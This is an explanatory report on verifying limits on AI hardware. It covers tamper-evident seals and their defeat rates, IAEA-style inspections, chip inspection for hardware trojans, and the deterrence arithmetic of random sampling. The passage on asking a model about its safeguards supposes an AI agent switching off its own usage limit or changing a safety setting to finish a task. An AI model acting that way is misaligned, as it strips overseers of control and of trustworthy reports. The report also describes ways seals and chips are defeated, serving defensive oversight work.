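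Repeating AI computations requires powerful chips, which are the hardest to trust. Cankaya proposes that a simple trusted device give an untrusted accelerator the inputs but withhold the prover's claimed answer. The accelerator then cannot return a matching answer without repeating the computation.

Each side has to trust only its own device. The parts both sides must inspect are simple optical components and enclosures. A basic splitter is two strands of glass fused together, with no circuits in which to hide anything. The sceptic's argument is much weaker here, because an adversary who alters one device controls only one of several reports that have to match.

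The protection depends on the devices failing independently. For example, if an adversary had an independent 10% chance of corrupting each of three devices, the chance of corrupting all three would be 1 in 1,000. If all three contained the same flawed component, that chance could be as high as 1 in 10. Cankaya therefore wants the devices to share as little hardware and code as possible.

Physical guarding remains essential because the system would rely on trust in an inspected building instead of trust in chips. The taps record only traffic that passes through them, so a hidden cable would defeat the system even if no chip in it were compromised. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the cabling and everyone who enters, and doubts that seals or sensors will make guards unnecessary in the foreseeable future.

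Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to be deployable within weeks or months using existing components. These are still goals. The cross-checking taps need engineering tests and trial attacks, and Cankaya invites experts to find mistakes in the draft.

### Asking an AI model about its safeguards

If the regulator asks an AI model whether its safeguards are intact, the model computes its answer from its weights, its adapters, its system prompt and the question. Someone who removed the safeguards by changing any of these could also change the answer, perhaps with a single sentence in the system prompt. As in Thompson's problem, the altered part produces the report.

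An honest answer would be weak evidence as well. A language model has no built-in way to read the hash of its own weights or the settings of a safety module. Unless another program supplies that information, its answer that its safeguards are intact is only a plausible sentence. Suppose 99% of intact models and 97% of altered ones answer "yes" when asked whether their safeguards are intact. A "yes" is then only 1.02 times as likely from an intact model, so it should hardly affect the regulator's opinion. A "no" would be three times as likely from an altered model, which is a reason to investigate but not proof.

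The problem is worse for an AI agent with administrative rights. If the agent has switched off its own usage limit, the regulator would be asking it to report a change it made itself.

Testing the safeguards is more informative than asking the model about them. The regulator could send the model requests that it ought to refuse, chosen so that nobody could prepare the answers in advance. These tests might still miss an alteration that takes effect only in special circumstances, such as on particular hardware. The model could also pass on a fresh signed attestation from the safety module. The regulator could check the module's signature without relying on anything the model says.

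### What the alterer did not control

A system can reveal that it has been altered only with the help of something that whoever altered it did not control. What will work depends on who that is. The module's private key may be enough against a technician who can change software but can't reach the key. The company can open the module, so the regulator needs something outside it, such as its own timer or a guarded probe. If a state designed the chips, another state would want to check them with devices it built itself.

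The system still contributes to the evidence, because the timed challenge tests its memory and the current in its power cable can reveal an alteration. But the regulator can trust the result only as much as it trusts that whoever altered the system never reached the key, the timer or the probe.

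## What seals, enclosures and inspections have shown

A guarded probe or sealed module helps the regulator only if someone can tell when an intruder has got past the guard or seal. Most public evidence on detecting such intrusions comes from objects cheaper than AI accelerators, such as cargo containers, electricity meters and voting machines.

### The Los Alamos tests

The largest set of results comes from Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* (Johnston, Garcia and Grace, 1995) reports tests of 79 seals that work without electrical power, some of them in use or under consideration for nuclear security and arms control. The team defeated all of them with quick, low-tech methods.

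In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia extended the work to 94 seals, including 28 kinds of adhesive tape, 18 metal cables, three electronic seals and two fibre-optic designs. An attack counted as a defeat only if it gave access to the contents without leaving evidence that the seal's usual inspection protocol could detect. The team demonstrated 132 defeats, with at least one for every seal.

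| | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per defeat | 4.3 minutes | 3 seconds | 125 minutes |
| Cost per defeat | $56 | $0.15 | $750 |

The times are for a well-practised person working alone. The costs cover everything needed for a first attempt, so a second attack on the same kind of seal would be much cheaper.

The correlation between a seal's price and the time needed to defeat it was only 0.08, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers had expected the most expensive seals to be the hardest to beat, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Breaking and Entering Is Their Business* (1997). On average, an extra dollar in price added less than a second to the time needed to defeat a seal. If the regulator in the example paid a dollar more for each of 10,000 seals, it would spend an extra $10,000 to delay an intruder who opened 100 modules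 by less than two minutes.

Johnston and Garcia describe one likely reason. People who build high-tech systems often understand electronics well but have little experience of physical security, and their confidence in the technology can lead them to overlook simple attacks. A buyer may then pay for sophisticated features that an intruder can bypass.

Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, demonstrated 289 attacks on a further 198 seals. Again, every seal was defeated quickly with methods available to almost anyone, and the high-tech seals were no harder to defeat than many of the low-tech ones.

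These studies show what a skilled attacker can do after practising, not how often ordinary thieves escape notice, and the seals tested are now more than 20 years old. But a practised attacker is the right one for the regulator to worry about, because the company can buy the same seals and rehearse on spare modules.

An attack defeats a seal only if the usual inspection misses it, so better inspection can make the same seal effective. Johnston and Garcia thought most seals would benefit from changes to the procedures for using them. They believed that for many seals, detection would improve dramatically if security staff knew the likeliest attacks and watched for them. This was expert judgement rather than a measured result, but it's plausible, because an inspector who only tugs at a seal will miss damage that a magnifying glass would show. By 2002, Johnston and colleagues were reporting that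 users almost never made even simple changes of this kind.

Seals are one part of a security programme, and Los Alamos National Laboratory cautioned that defeating a seal does not automatically mean the programme has failed. A technician who resealed a module perfectly might still appear in the door records, or might have destroyed the module's key by opening it.

### New Jersey's voting machines

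New Jersey relied on seals to protect electronic voting machines that kept no paper record of each vote. Anyone who replaced a machine's program could change its count. Andrew Appel, a Princeton computer scientist and an expert witness in a lawsuit over the machines, examined the seals in *Security Seals on Voting Machines* (2011).

During the lawsuit the state introduced new kinds of seal, and Appel showed that they too could be removed and replaced without obvious signs. He concluded that the state's protocols for using seals had not been effective at all.

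Buying a different seal was easy but left most of the problem unsolved. A numbered seal is useful only if someone records the number when applying it, a second person checks it later, and both know what to do if it differs. A regulator that put numbered seals on 10,000 modules but left the list with the company would repeat the mistake of changing the seal without fixing how it is checked.

### How nuclear inspectors combine seals, cameras and visits

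The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Like the regulator, it works in buildings that belong to the party under suspicion. It doesn't expect any single device to be enough.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency seal a storage container after measuring the nuclear material in it, so that they don't have to measure everything again at the next visit. The agency's traditional metal seal has unique markings inside, which staff record before use and compare when an inspector brings the seal back. Newer electronic seals monitor a loop of optical fibre and record the time of any opening.

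A seal doesn't record what happens around the container, so the agency also installs cameras. They take pictures often enough that nobody could move the container between shots. The agency uses its own cameras, in housings that show signs of tampering, and the cameras sign their images so that the operator can't substitute others. If a seal breaks, the pictures may show whether a forklift hit it or someone cut it.

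Inspectors visit, sometimes at short notice, to check the seals and pictures against the material itself. They count containers, measure samples and replace seals. If a seal or camera has failed, they have lost what the agency calls continuity of knowledge and may have to measure the material again.

Petrie and Aarne think such seals and round-the-clock cameras would be fairly simple to adapt to AI hardware, and this is probably true of the equipment. The remedy for a gap in monitoring would carry over only in part. Inspectors can still weigh plutonium after a seal breaks, but they can't go back and measure a training job that has finished. The regulator could re-examine the module and restore confidence in its future records, but it would need other evidence, such as power readings, to find out what the accelerator did during the gap.

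### What is different about AI hardware

Heat is a major obstacle to enclosing AI accelerators. A single NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small room heater, and an enclosure that keeps tools out tends to trap that heat. Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to remove it. Air could flow through a metal foam that leaves no straight path inside, and radio measurements could be used to check that nobody has altered the foam. In a liquid-cooled system, coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat through the wall to a second loop outside, so no pipe would have to cross the wall.

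Maintenance is another difficulty, because servers break down and technicians have to open them, whereas a container of spent fuel can stay shut for years. Having many servers makes this worse, since even a low rate of damaged seals produces a steady flow of cases to investigate. The company also holds the hardware all the time, while the regulator sees it only on visits.

The largest AI systems are in relatively few buildings, so a small inspectorate could visit all of them. Data centres typically have cameras already, but the company could edit the recordings, so the regulator would need its own cameras or at least signed footage.

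The units are also expensive enough to justify individual records and decent protection. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that an acceptable added cost would be 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulation required it and 20% with high-level political support. Even 1% of a $30,000 accelerator is $300, far more than most seals cost. The Los Alamos results suggest spending much of that money on inspectors.

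### Chip, server, rack or building

A protective boundary can go around a single accelerator, a tray of several, a rack or a whole building. A smaller boundary gives an intruder less surface to search for weaknesses and exposes fewer accelerators if it fails, while a larger one is quicker to design and easier to fit around existing equipment.

Maintenance affects the choice strongly. If the data centre has about five interruptions a day, the rate implied by Meta's training run, the interruptions would be distributed as follows:

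| Boundary around | Number of boundaries | Average time between interruptions inside one |
|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 10,000 | About 5½ years |
| A tray of 4 | 2,500 | About 16 months |
| A rack of 72 | 139 | About 4 weeks |
| The building | 1 | About 5 hours |

Technicians would not need to open the enclosures for every interruption, because many need only a restart. Even so, it seems unrealistic for a rack to stay sealed for years unless it contains spare accelerators to take over from failed ones. According to Petrie and Aarne, using spares would be simpler in NVIDIA's NVL72, whose accelerators communicate through central switches, than in Google's grid layouts, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

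A tamper-evident boundary around just the chip is small enough to be added early in the supply chain, and an intruder would probably need advanced laboratory equipment to alter the circuits inside it. If the boundary sits between the chip and its cooling plate, it has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. All data leaving the chip crosses the boundary, so the chip should ideally encrypt that data.

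Designers can build an enclosure around a server tray or rack to standard rack dimensions without redesigning the accelerators, but an intruder who opens one rack reaches 72 accelerators at once. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for the systems that process protected models to sit in shielded racks, which limit the radio signals that escape. This protects an AI company's secrets from outsiders but gives a regulator little assurance, because the company can open its own racks.

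A boundary around the building needs no changes to the servers, and technicians can work inside it without breaking it. The SL5 standard calls for double-door vestibules at every entrance, to stop anyone from slipping in behind an authorised person. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities, with one-way data links, to protect AI models from the most capable states. RAND thinks these facilities could be built now with proven technology.

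Both designs assume that the threat comes from outside and that the owner wants the protection to work. A regulator would have to add guards or sensors under its own control and record what people do inside. Otherwise the owner's technicians could pass every checkpoint with valid badges and alter the modules.

Cankaya would pair continuous monitoring of the building with occasional inspections of seals and simple optical components, chosen at random. The verifier's own sensors would send nothing out of the building except an alarm, so the prover need not fear that the verifier is spying on its work.

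MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* combines cheap enclosures, sensors, signal jamming, unannounced inspections and physical security. It estimates that the materials would cost less than 1% as much as the monitored cluster. This estimate doesn't include salaries for guards and inspectors.

The boundaries can be nested. Petrie and Aarne recommend this because an outer enclosure makes it harder to bring tools close to the chip. In the example, the regulator might seal each safety module permanently, since it is small and gives off little heat, but allow technicians to open the servers around it. They could then repair a fan or a network card without breaking the module's seal.

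### Opening chips to look for changes

No enclosure can reveal a change made before it was closed. The remaining check is to open some chips and compare them with their design. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy have tested how well this works.

A chip contains hundreds of thousands of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that perform simple logical operations. Swapping one cell for another can change the chip's behaviour. The researchers had four chips, with smallest features nominally between 28 and 90 nanometres, and the design files for each. Because they couldn't alter a finished chip, one of them secretly changed the design files in 40 places. The others photographed the chips with an electron microscope and searched for mismatches between the images and the files.

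Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reported in 2023 that researchers had found 37 of 40 chip alterations. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can hide a row of cells. The software also flagged about 500 unaltered cells.

The 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells are a low rate, roughly 1 in 3,000, but only about 7% of the alarms (37 of 537) were real. In a chip with a single altered cell, that share would be smaller still, so someone has to examine each flagged cell before accusing a factory.

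The researchers hoped that cleaner images and better software would catch the rest. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) tested this on the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. Their method compares the positions of vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots, and averages many copies of each cell to remove noise. It found every planted change and raised fewer false alarms than the earlier method on three of the four chips. It raised more on the 65-nanometre chip because it often mistook bright flaws in the images for vias.

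The same study found that every chip had some pairs of cells that looked identical or nearly so but had different functions, a problem that sharper images alone may not solve. Lookalike pairs were most common on the chip with the smallest features. In most pairs, one cell produces a 1 where the other produces a 0. Dorschel and colleagues used such a pair to design a backdoor for a small processor, and the change would be invisible in images of this kind.

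The remedy is fairly easy if designers apply it early. Software can list the lookalike pairs, and a designer can avoid using them with little effect on chip area or speed. This would suit a safety module well. Because the module needs far less computing power than an accelerator, its designers could also choose an older manufacturing process with larger features that are easier to inspect.

The results have limits that matter for a regulator. Dorschel and colleagues assume that the design is trustworthy and that the attacker only swaps standard cells. They leave out subtler changes, such as the altered dopants that Cankaya worries about. Some methods can reveal dopants, but applying them evenly across a whole chip would be expensive and difficult.

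High-resolution inspection also usually destroys the chip. X-rays can leave it intact, but they either need a particle accelerator or show less detail. Inspectors can therefore open only a sample. Opening one chip may reveal a change to the master pattern from which a factory prints its chips, because every copy has the flaw, but it will not reveal that someone altered a different module after delivery.

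The regulator should choose which modules to sample after they are installed, because if the company chose, it would send good ones. Cankaya proposes something similar for optical components. Technicians should be able to swap them while the system runs, so that inspectors can take any of them to a laboratory at short notice.

### Tamper-resistant chips and enclosures in 2026

Enclosures for small security devices have a longer record than those for accelerators. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four products with the highest FIPS 140 rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. The lack of public breaks is limited evidence of their security, because the makers publish little about how the protection works, and a government that defeated one would have no reason to announce it.

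Chip manufacturers have begun to build similar protection into the chip package. In *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (September 2026), AMD advised customers at high risk of physical attack to consider tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures, and coatings that make the back of the chip harder to reach. Two months later, the company announced chips with built-in protection for the back.

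AMD's new Versal TR devices have a second piece of silicon, full of sensors, bonded across the whole back of the main chip. The chip will not start if someone tampers with this layer or removes it, according to AMD's announcement, published by TechPowerUp as *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. The devices also detect glitches, sudden disturbances in the power supply that can make a chip skip a security check. The first samples are due in the second half of 2027 and production in the first half of 2028.

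In the terms used for the safety modules, the bonded layer provides resistance, its sensors provide detection, and the refusal to start is a response. It is less certain that the design provides evidence, because AMD mentions no permanent record in its announcement that an inspector could read afterwards. A chip that does not start would fail to send its "all is well" signals, but so would a chip with an ordinary fault, so somebody would still have to find the cause.

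These chips are also not data-centre accelerators. They can perform at most 369 trillion simple operations per second, less than a fifth of what an NVIDIA H100 can do. AMD is aiming them at defence, critical infrastructure, financial technology and data-centre networking (Sugue, 2026, *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*). They could be more useful as safety modules that guard an accelerator from outside than as the accelerators themselves.

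The US Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes GUARD, a project that pairs a protective component with a commercial accelerator in roughly this way. A "root of security" checks that the surroundings are safe before it lets an NVIDIA GPU process critical information. Northrop Grumman leads the work, and the University of Maryland looks for vulnerabilities. The project team expected to move from an early concept to a prototype tested in realistic conditions (level 5 on the usual nine-level scale of technology readiness). GUARD is meant to protect the owner's data on hardware that an enemy might capture, so it too is mainly a system for detection and response.

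Progress on the enclosure that Petrie and Aarne proposed for AI accelerators is harder to judge. They expected a version that only gives evidence of tampering to be simpler and quicker to build than one that destroys the chip, since it probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. They wanted the whole flexHEG system ready for large-scale use by 2027. In April 2026, the Oxford paper *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* still listed enclosures for accelerators among proposed solutions.

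At least one company, TamperSec, is developing such enclosures for AI chips. In a recruitment notice on the online forum LessWrong, jonathan h writes that they prevent even nanometre-scale changes to the chips, and that the company was hiring engineers to design sensor layers. This is a company's description of its own product, without test results. Given the Los Alamos results, a regulator would want to see independent teams try to defeat such an enclosure, with time to practise, before relying on it.

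### One device or thousands

Petrie and Aarne accept that some older seals can be beaten, but they judge that tampering with a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators would be difficult to hide. Avoiding detection would be a greater obstacle than the time required. At the Los Alamos average of 4.3 minutes per seal, defeating 10,000 seals would take about 717 hours, so ten practised people could finish in nine working days. But they would also have to avoid the cameras, keep the secret and leave no mistake on any seal for an inspector to find.

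The company could use repairs to hide tampering. If each of the five daily interruptions gave technicians a reason to open a different server, the company could alter up to 1,800 modules a year without any unexplained openings. The regulator could make this much harder by sealing the modules separately from the servers and sending someone to watch whenever a module's seal has to be broken. It is therefore reasonable to expect that large-scale tampering would be noticed, but only in a data centre where someone independent checks the repairs.

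How much protection a large number of modules provides also depends on how the cost of an attack grows with each one. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and say the cost per additional device is hard to estimate. If a state had to spend $1 million on every module, altering 10,000 modules would cost $10 billion. If it spent $10 million developing a method and then $1,000 per module, the total would be $20 million, and the large number would offer little protection. The Los Alamos attacks followed the second pattern on a small scale, since the tools were reusable.

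Cankaya doubts that full assurance against a state will be possible soon, "if ever", without physical guarding, because a verifier does not know everything the state can do and the state can practise in secret on copies of the whole system. The state would still have to get through every layer of protection on each attempt, so Cankaya keeps seals as a helpful layer but adds cameras, sensors or vetted guards from diverse backgrounds.

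These judgements are compatible. Cankaya also accepts imperfect security, provided that any evasion is very likely to be caught or too small to matter, and relies on physical monitoring because seals and enclosures alone may not ensure this against a state. How much protection is enough depends on the rule being enforced. A company that wanted to exceed a limit on very large training jobs would have to alter thousands of modules, and seals with regular inspections could make that very risky. The same measures may be less effective against a spy who wants to copy a model, since the spy might need to alter only one module.

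## The gap between detecting an alteration and preventing harm

Suppose an inspector finds a red gash in the paint of module 4,117. She knows somebody has opened the module, but its accelerator may have been running without a limit for weeks, and her discovery doesn't undo any of that computation.

### The argument that evidence is enough

Many proposals for AI hardware rely on detection anyway, on roughly the following grounds:

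1. Anyone who would alter the modules wants to keep the alteration secret.
2. Inspections take place, and nobody can block or predict them.
3. Serious harm requires many altered modules.
4. The harm takes longer than the discovery.
5. Discovery leads to a penalty that outweighs the gain.
6. Therefore, a sensible company or state will leave the modules alone, and the regulator does not need to make alteration impossible.

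The argument is attractive because a tamper-evident seal costs a few dollars, whereas an enclosure that could keep out a determined state may not exist at any price. The conclusion more or less follows from the five premises, so an objector has to dispute at least one of them, and all five are open to dispute.

### Adversaries who hide and adversaries who don't

The argument is about a covert adversary, one that will cheat only if it is unlikely to be caught. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) developed the idea for cases in which several parties compute a joint result from private data, as in an electronic auction. Most earlier work had assumed either participants who follow the rules but try to learn more than they should, which led to protocols with weak protection, or participants who will do anything, which led to protocols that were usually too slow to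 use. Aumann and Lindell thought that many companies and governments fall in between, because they would cheat if they could but the embarrassment of exposure deters them.

Petrie and Aarne apply the idea to AI hardware. They treat a company under domestic regulation as covert, along with a state whose rivals are checking its compliance with a treaty. If the state broke the treaty openly, its rivals would not need a verification system to find out.

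However, a covert adversary can become overt, meaning willing to cheat even if everyone sees it. A state might alter its modules secretly until an inspector finds the first one, then expel the inspectors and alter the rest. Nuclear experts worry about a similar move called breakout, in which a state takes over a declared uranium enrichment plant and reconfigures it to make weapons material. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005) lists breakout among the main risks of such plants. Evidence of alteration still has some value in these cases, because a state forced into the open loses the advantage of surprise.

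Tamper evidence is less likely to deter a spy who will have left the country before anyone looks at the seal, or an AI agent that changes a safety setting to finish its task. A regulator can fine only the company that gave the agent administrative rights, which should make the company more careful but will not deter the agent.

### When cheating stops paying

Aumann and Lindell define the deterrence factor, *e*, as a lower bound on the probability that the other parties will detect cheating, whatever method the adversary chooses. The regulator therefore has to work out *e* for the company plan that is hardest to detect, rather than for a typical one.

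The 2007 version of Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* explains why *e* has to be tied to the chance of detection when an adversary actually cheats. An adversary that behaves honestly 99% of the time and cheats at random the other 1% cannot be caught more than 1% of the time overall, however good the check is.

Their protocol achieves a high *e* with a spot check. One party prepares, say, ten encrypted copies of the same computation, and the other asks to inspect nine chosen at random. A cheat who has corrupted one copy escapes only if that copy is the one left unopened, so *e* is about 90%. Ruling out successful cheating altogether would take far more computation.

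Simple arithmetic shows how large *e* has to be. Let *G* be the company's gain from cheating and *L* the penalty if the regulator catches it. If discovery also cancels the gain, the company can expect (1 − *e*)*G* − *eL*, which is negative when

*e* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If the company keeps the gain even after discovery, it can expect *G* − *eL*, which is negative only when

*e* > *G*/*L*.

| Penalty | *e* must exceed, if discovery cancels the gain | *e* must exceed, if the company keeps the gain |
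|---|---|---|
| Four times the gain | 20% | 25% |
| Twice the gain | 33% | 50% |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | No rate is enough |
| Half the gain | 67% | No rate is enough |

If the penalty is smaller than the gain, a company that keeps the gain will profit even if the regulator catches it every time. Aumann and Lindell make the same point about a bank robber who gets to keep the stolen money. The strictest of their three definitions of security therefore requires that a cheat who is caught learns nothing.

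A regulator may discover a secret AI training job before or after it finishes. If the regulator stops the job halfway, the company gains little from it. Once the job is finished, the regulator can order the company to delete the model but can't be sure that no copy remains. The speed of discovery therefore affects how severe the penalty has to be.

The formulas assume that the company knows *e* and judges a risk by its average outcome. Managers who overestimate their ability to avoid detection will cheat at values of *e* that should deter them, while cautious managers will be deterred at lower values.

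### What 60 inspections can find

Suppose the regulator examines 60 of the 10,000 modules, chosen at random, after the company has altered *k* of them. The chance that at least one inspection lands on an altered module is about

1 − (1 − *k*/10,000)⁶⁰.

If inspectors notice only half of the alterations in front of them, *k*/2 replaces *k*.

| Altered modules | Chance of detection if inspectors notice every alteration | If they notice half |
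|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 500 | 95% | 78% |
| 100 | 45% | 26% |
| 10 | 6% | 3% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Inspecting 0.6% of the modules is thus enough to make large-scale tampering very risky. The chance of detection depends on the share of modules altered, not on the size of the fleet. In a fleet of a million with 5% altered, 60 inspections would also find at least one altered module about 95% of the time.

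Small-scale tampering is harder to detect and deter. To have a 95% chance of finding one of ten altered modules, inspectors would have to examine about 2,600. If they examined a new random sample of 60 every month and the traces lasted, they would have about a 51% chance of finding at least one of the ten within a year. If discovery cancelled the company's gain and brought a penalty of four times that gain, a company facing a single round of 60 inspections would still profit on average from altering up to about 37 modules. To deter it from altering ten, the penalty would have to be at least 16 times the gain.

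### How many altered modules a harm requires

Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators. Meta's Llama 3 run used 16,000, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 for 56 days to train its V3 model, according to Petrie and Aarne. If the company in the example secretly repeated DeepSeek's run on altered hardware, the chance of 60 inspections missing it would be about one in a million, or one in 650 if inspectors noticed only half of the alterations.

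A thief may need only one altered device to copy a model. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that a leading model's weights are the product of hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, data and engineering, and that a thief can use further training to remove the model's safeguards. The thief then has a permanent, unrestricted copy, whereas a user who tricks a chatbot with a clever prompt gets only a few bad answers. No later inspection can take that copy back, and the risk of detection is only 0.6%.

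Other harms fall in between, and some require less computation than they used to. Ansari notes that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training. One per cent of DeepSeek's run would occupy about 20 accelerators for 56 days, and 60 inspections would have only an 11% chance of finding at least one of them.

A company could also divide a large job among several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large training run, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. But dividing the job would help the company avoid detection only if some of the sites were exempt from inspection. If 2,048 altered modules were spread over five sites of 10,000 modules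 each, and inspectors made 60 inspections at each site, detection would still be almost certain.

A more serious objection is that a single change can sometimes have the same effect as altering thousands of chips. Petrie and Aarne's list of threats includes a firmware flaw that can be exploited on every device, stolen authorisation keys, and hidden links that join supposedly separate clusters. Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to alter thousands of chips one by one, but takes a backdoor inserted at the factory much more seriously because it would affect an entire production run. Every chip inspected would then be altered, and the inspectors would probably not detect the alteration in any of them. The regulator has to protect its keys and check the design separately, because inspecting more chips will not do either.

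### Inspections that fail to happen

Inspections can't deter anyone if they are planned but not carried out. Cochran reported in 2005 that limited resources and the resistance of member states kept nuclear inspections less frequent than the IAEA's goals required. The concealment methods listed in the IAEA's safeguards glossary include obstructing inspectors and borrowing nuclear material from another facility for the duration of a visit. The company could similarly bring in unaltered modules from another building the night before an inspection.

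Regulators have fairly good ways to counter this. They can treat a refused inspection as a failed one, arrive unannounced, and inspect two buildings on the same day. Borrowed modules would also have the wrong private keys. Regulators could go further and station people permanently on the site. Gekker and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a possible model for continuous checks on AI companies. The commission has at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor.

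Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about inspections than about most of the technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras now, while many of the more sophisticated mechanisms need years of research. Scher and Thiergart conclude that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready, if governments have the political will to grant it.

A promise to allow inspections does not guarantee a working inspection system. Petrie and Aarne cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a case in which impromptu inspections made secret violations more costly. The example is weak because the convention has no inspection system of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after signing it.

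### Detection in time

Cochran quotes the objective of nuclear safeguards as the "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and deterrence "by the risk of early detection". A significant quantity is roughly what a state would need for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. To decide what counts as timely, the IAEA estimates how long a state would take to turn each kind of material into finished bomb components, assuming it had already built and tested everything else.

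| Diverted material | Time to make bomb components | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Pure compounds of these | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

Cochran finds the one-month goal hard to defend. It is too long to catch a state that needs only ten days, which is realistic because, by Cochran's estimate, the United States made the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. A month also leaves too little time for diplomacy, since the agency's staff must report to its board, and the board to the UN Security Council, before anybody puts pressure on the state.

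To prevent harm from altered AI hardware, a regulator needs to detect the alteration and respond before the harm occurs. Suppose a company alters its modules and starts a 56-day training run the day after an inspection. If inspections are monthly, the regulator has at least 26 days to respond between the next inspection and the end of the run. If they are quarterly, the run may end before the next inspection.

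Spreading the inspections out reveals alterations sooner than monthly visits do. Suppose a resident inspector examines two random modules a day, which is still 60 a month. With 2,048 altered modules, she would find the first after two and a half days on average, or five days if she noticed only half of the alterations she examined.

The company could respond by hurrying. DeepSeek's run took 2,048 × 56 ≈ 115,000 accelerator-days, so all 10,000 accelerators could do the same work in about 11½ days if it divided perfectly. But then every module would be altered, and the inspector would examine one on the first morning. If the company used 500 accelerators to attract less attention, the job would take about 230 days. Over that time she would examine some 460 modules, 5% of them altered. In both cases she can expect to examine an altered module about 23 times before the job is done, because using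 fewer accelerators makes the job proportionally longer. The IAEA similarly distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes many small amounts.

Fine-tuning with 1% of the computation lowers the expected number of hits to 0.23, which gives about a 20% chance of discovery before the job is finished. That is the threshold for a penalty of four times the gain.

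Any such schedule is too slow to stop theft. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second link could carry out of the building in about two and a quarter hours. At two inspections a day, the inspector would need nearly 14 years on average to reach the one altered module. An "all is well" signal sent every minute might stop at once if the thief disturbed the module, but a person or an automatic mechanism would still have to cut the connection within two hours, possibly at night.

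### Whether a penalty would follow

The *L* in the formulas is the penalty the company actually expects. If a court could impose a fine of eight times the gain but the company puts the chance of a conviction at one in four, *L* is only twice the gain, and the thresholds rise from 11% and 12.5% to 33% and 50%. Petrie and Aarne expect companies to prefer methods that leave room for denial, such as exploiting a firmware flaw that they can claim not to have known about. (What a regulator needs in order to convince a court or a foreign government is a separate problem from finding the altered module.)

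A company also cannot lose more than it is worth. If its managers believe that an unapproved model would be worth more than that, no fine can exceed the gain they expect. The regulator then has to either make the managers personally liable or prevent them from keeping the gain, for instance by stopping the job before it finishes.

States are even harder to penalize, because other states have to impose the penalties. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines verification and enforcement measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements, but its analysis stops at detection and leaves open what response would deter a violator. This is perhaps the weakest part of the case for tamper-evidence, because better seals make discovery more likely but don't make anyone more willing to sanction a powerful state.

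### Claims about the past and promises about the future

Whether evidence of tampering is enough also depends on what the company wants to prove. Suppose it states in January that it trained nothing above the limit last year. The regulator can inspect the modules and their records. If the modules are intact, the records support the claim, but if many have been altered, the company has failed to prove it. The inspection can happen afterwards because the claim is about the past.

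If a state promises to keep its accelerators below the limit for the next two years, intact seals in January don't guarantee compliance in March. The state could decide in March to break its promise openly, and visibly broken seals would not deter it. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider tamper-evidence sufficient for verifying past use, provided that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices undetected. For guarantees about future use, they want the enclosure to disable the accelerator permanently before an intruder can remove the limit.

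A 2024 CNAS report similarly distinguishes between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. CNAS recommends starting with firmware updates that tie exported chips to a licence, then introducing tamper-evident chips, which it thinks could be secure enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware. Later generations would work towards "tamper-proofing", which would reduce the need for inspections. CNAS estimates that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years.

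Ansari argues that the hardware should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminal groups. For states with advanced chip laboratories, Ansari asks only that an attack leave evidence that a later inspection can find, following the IAEA's model. This standard is reasonable for treaties about large training runs, where a state would have to attack thousands of chips, but it depends on the treaty partners being able to inspect and willing to react.

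Gekker and colleagues want much stronger protection because they aim to prevent theft of model weights. They asked more than 20 experts to rank priorities for AI security, and a "secure weight module" came eighth in importance. This device would hold a model's weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant enclosure, with an interface so narrow that a user could get answers out but not weights. Gekker and colleagues say its protection would have to go beyond FIPS 140-3. The complete module is probably several years from production. Even with the module in place, a rival could train an imitation on the model's answers, a problem the researchers regard as unsolved.

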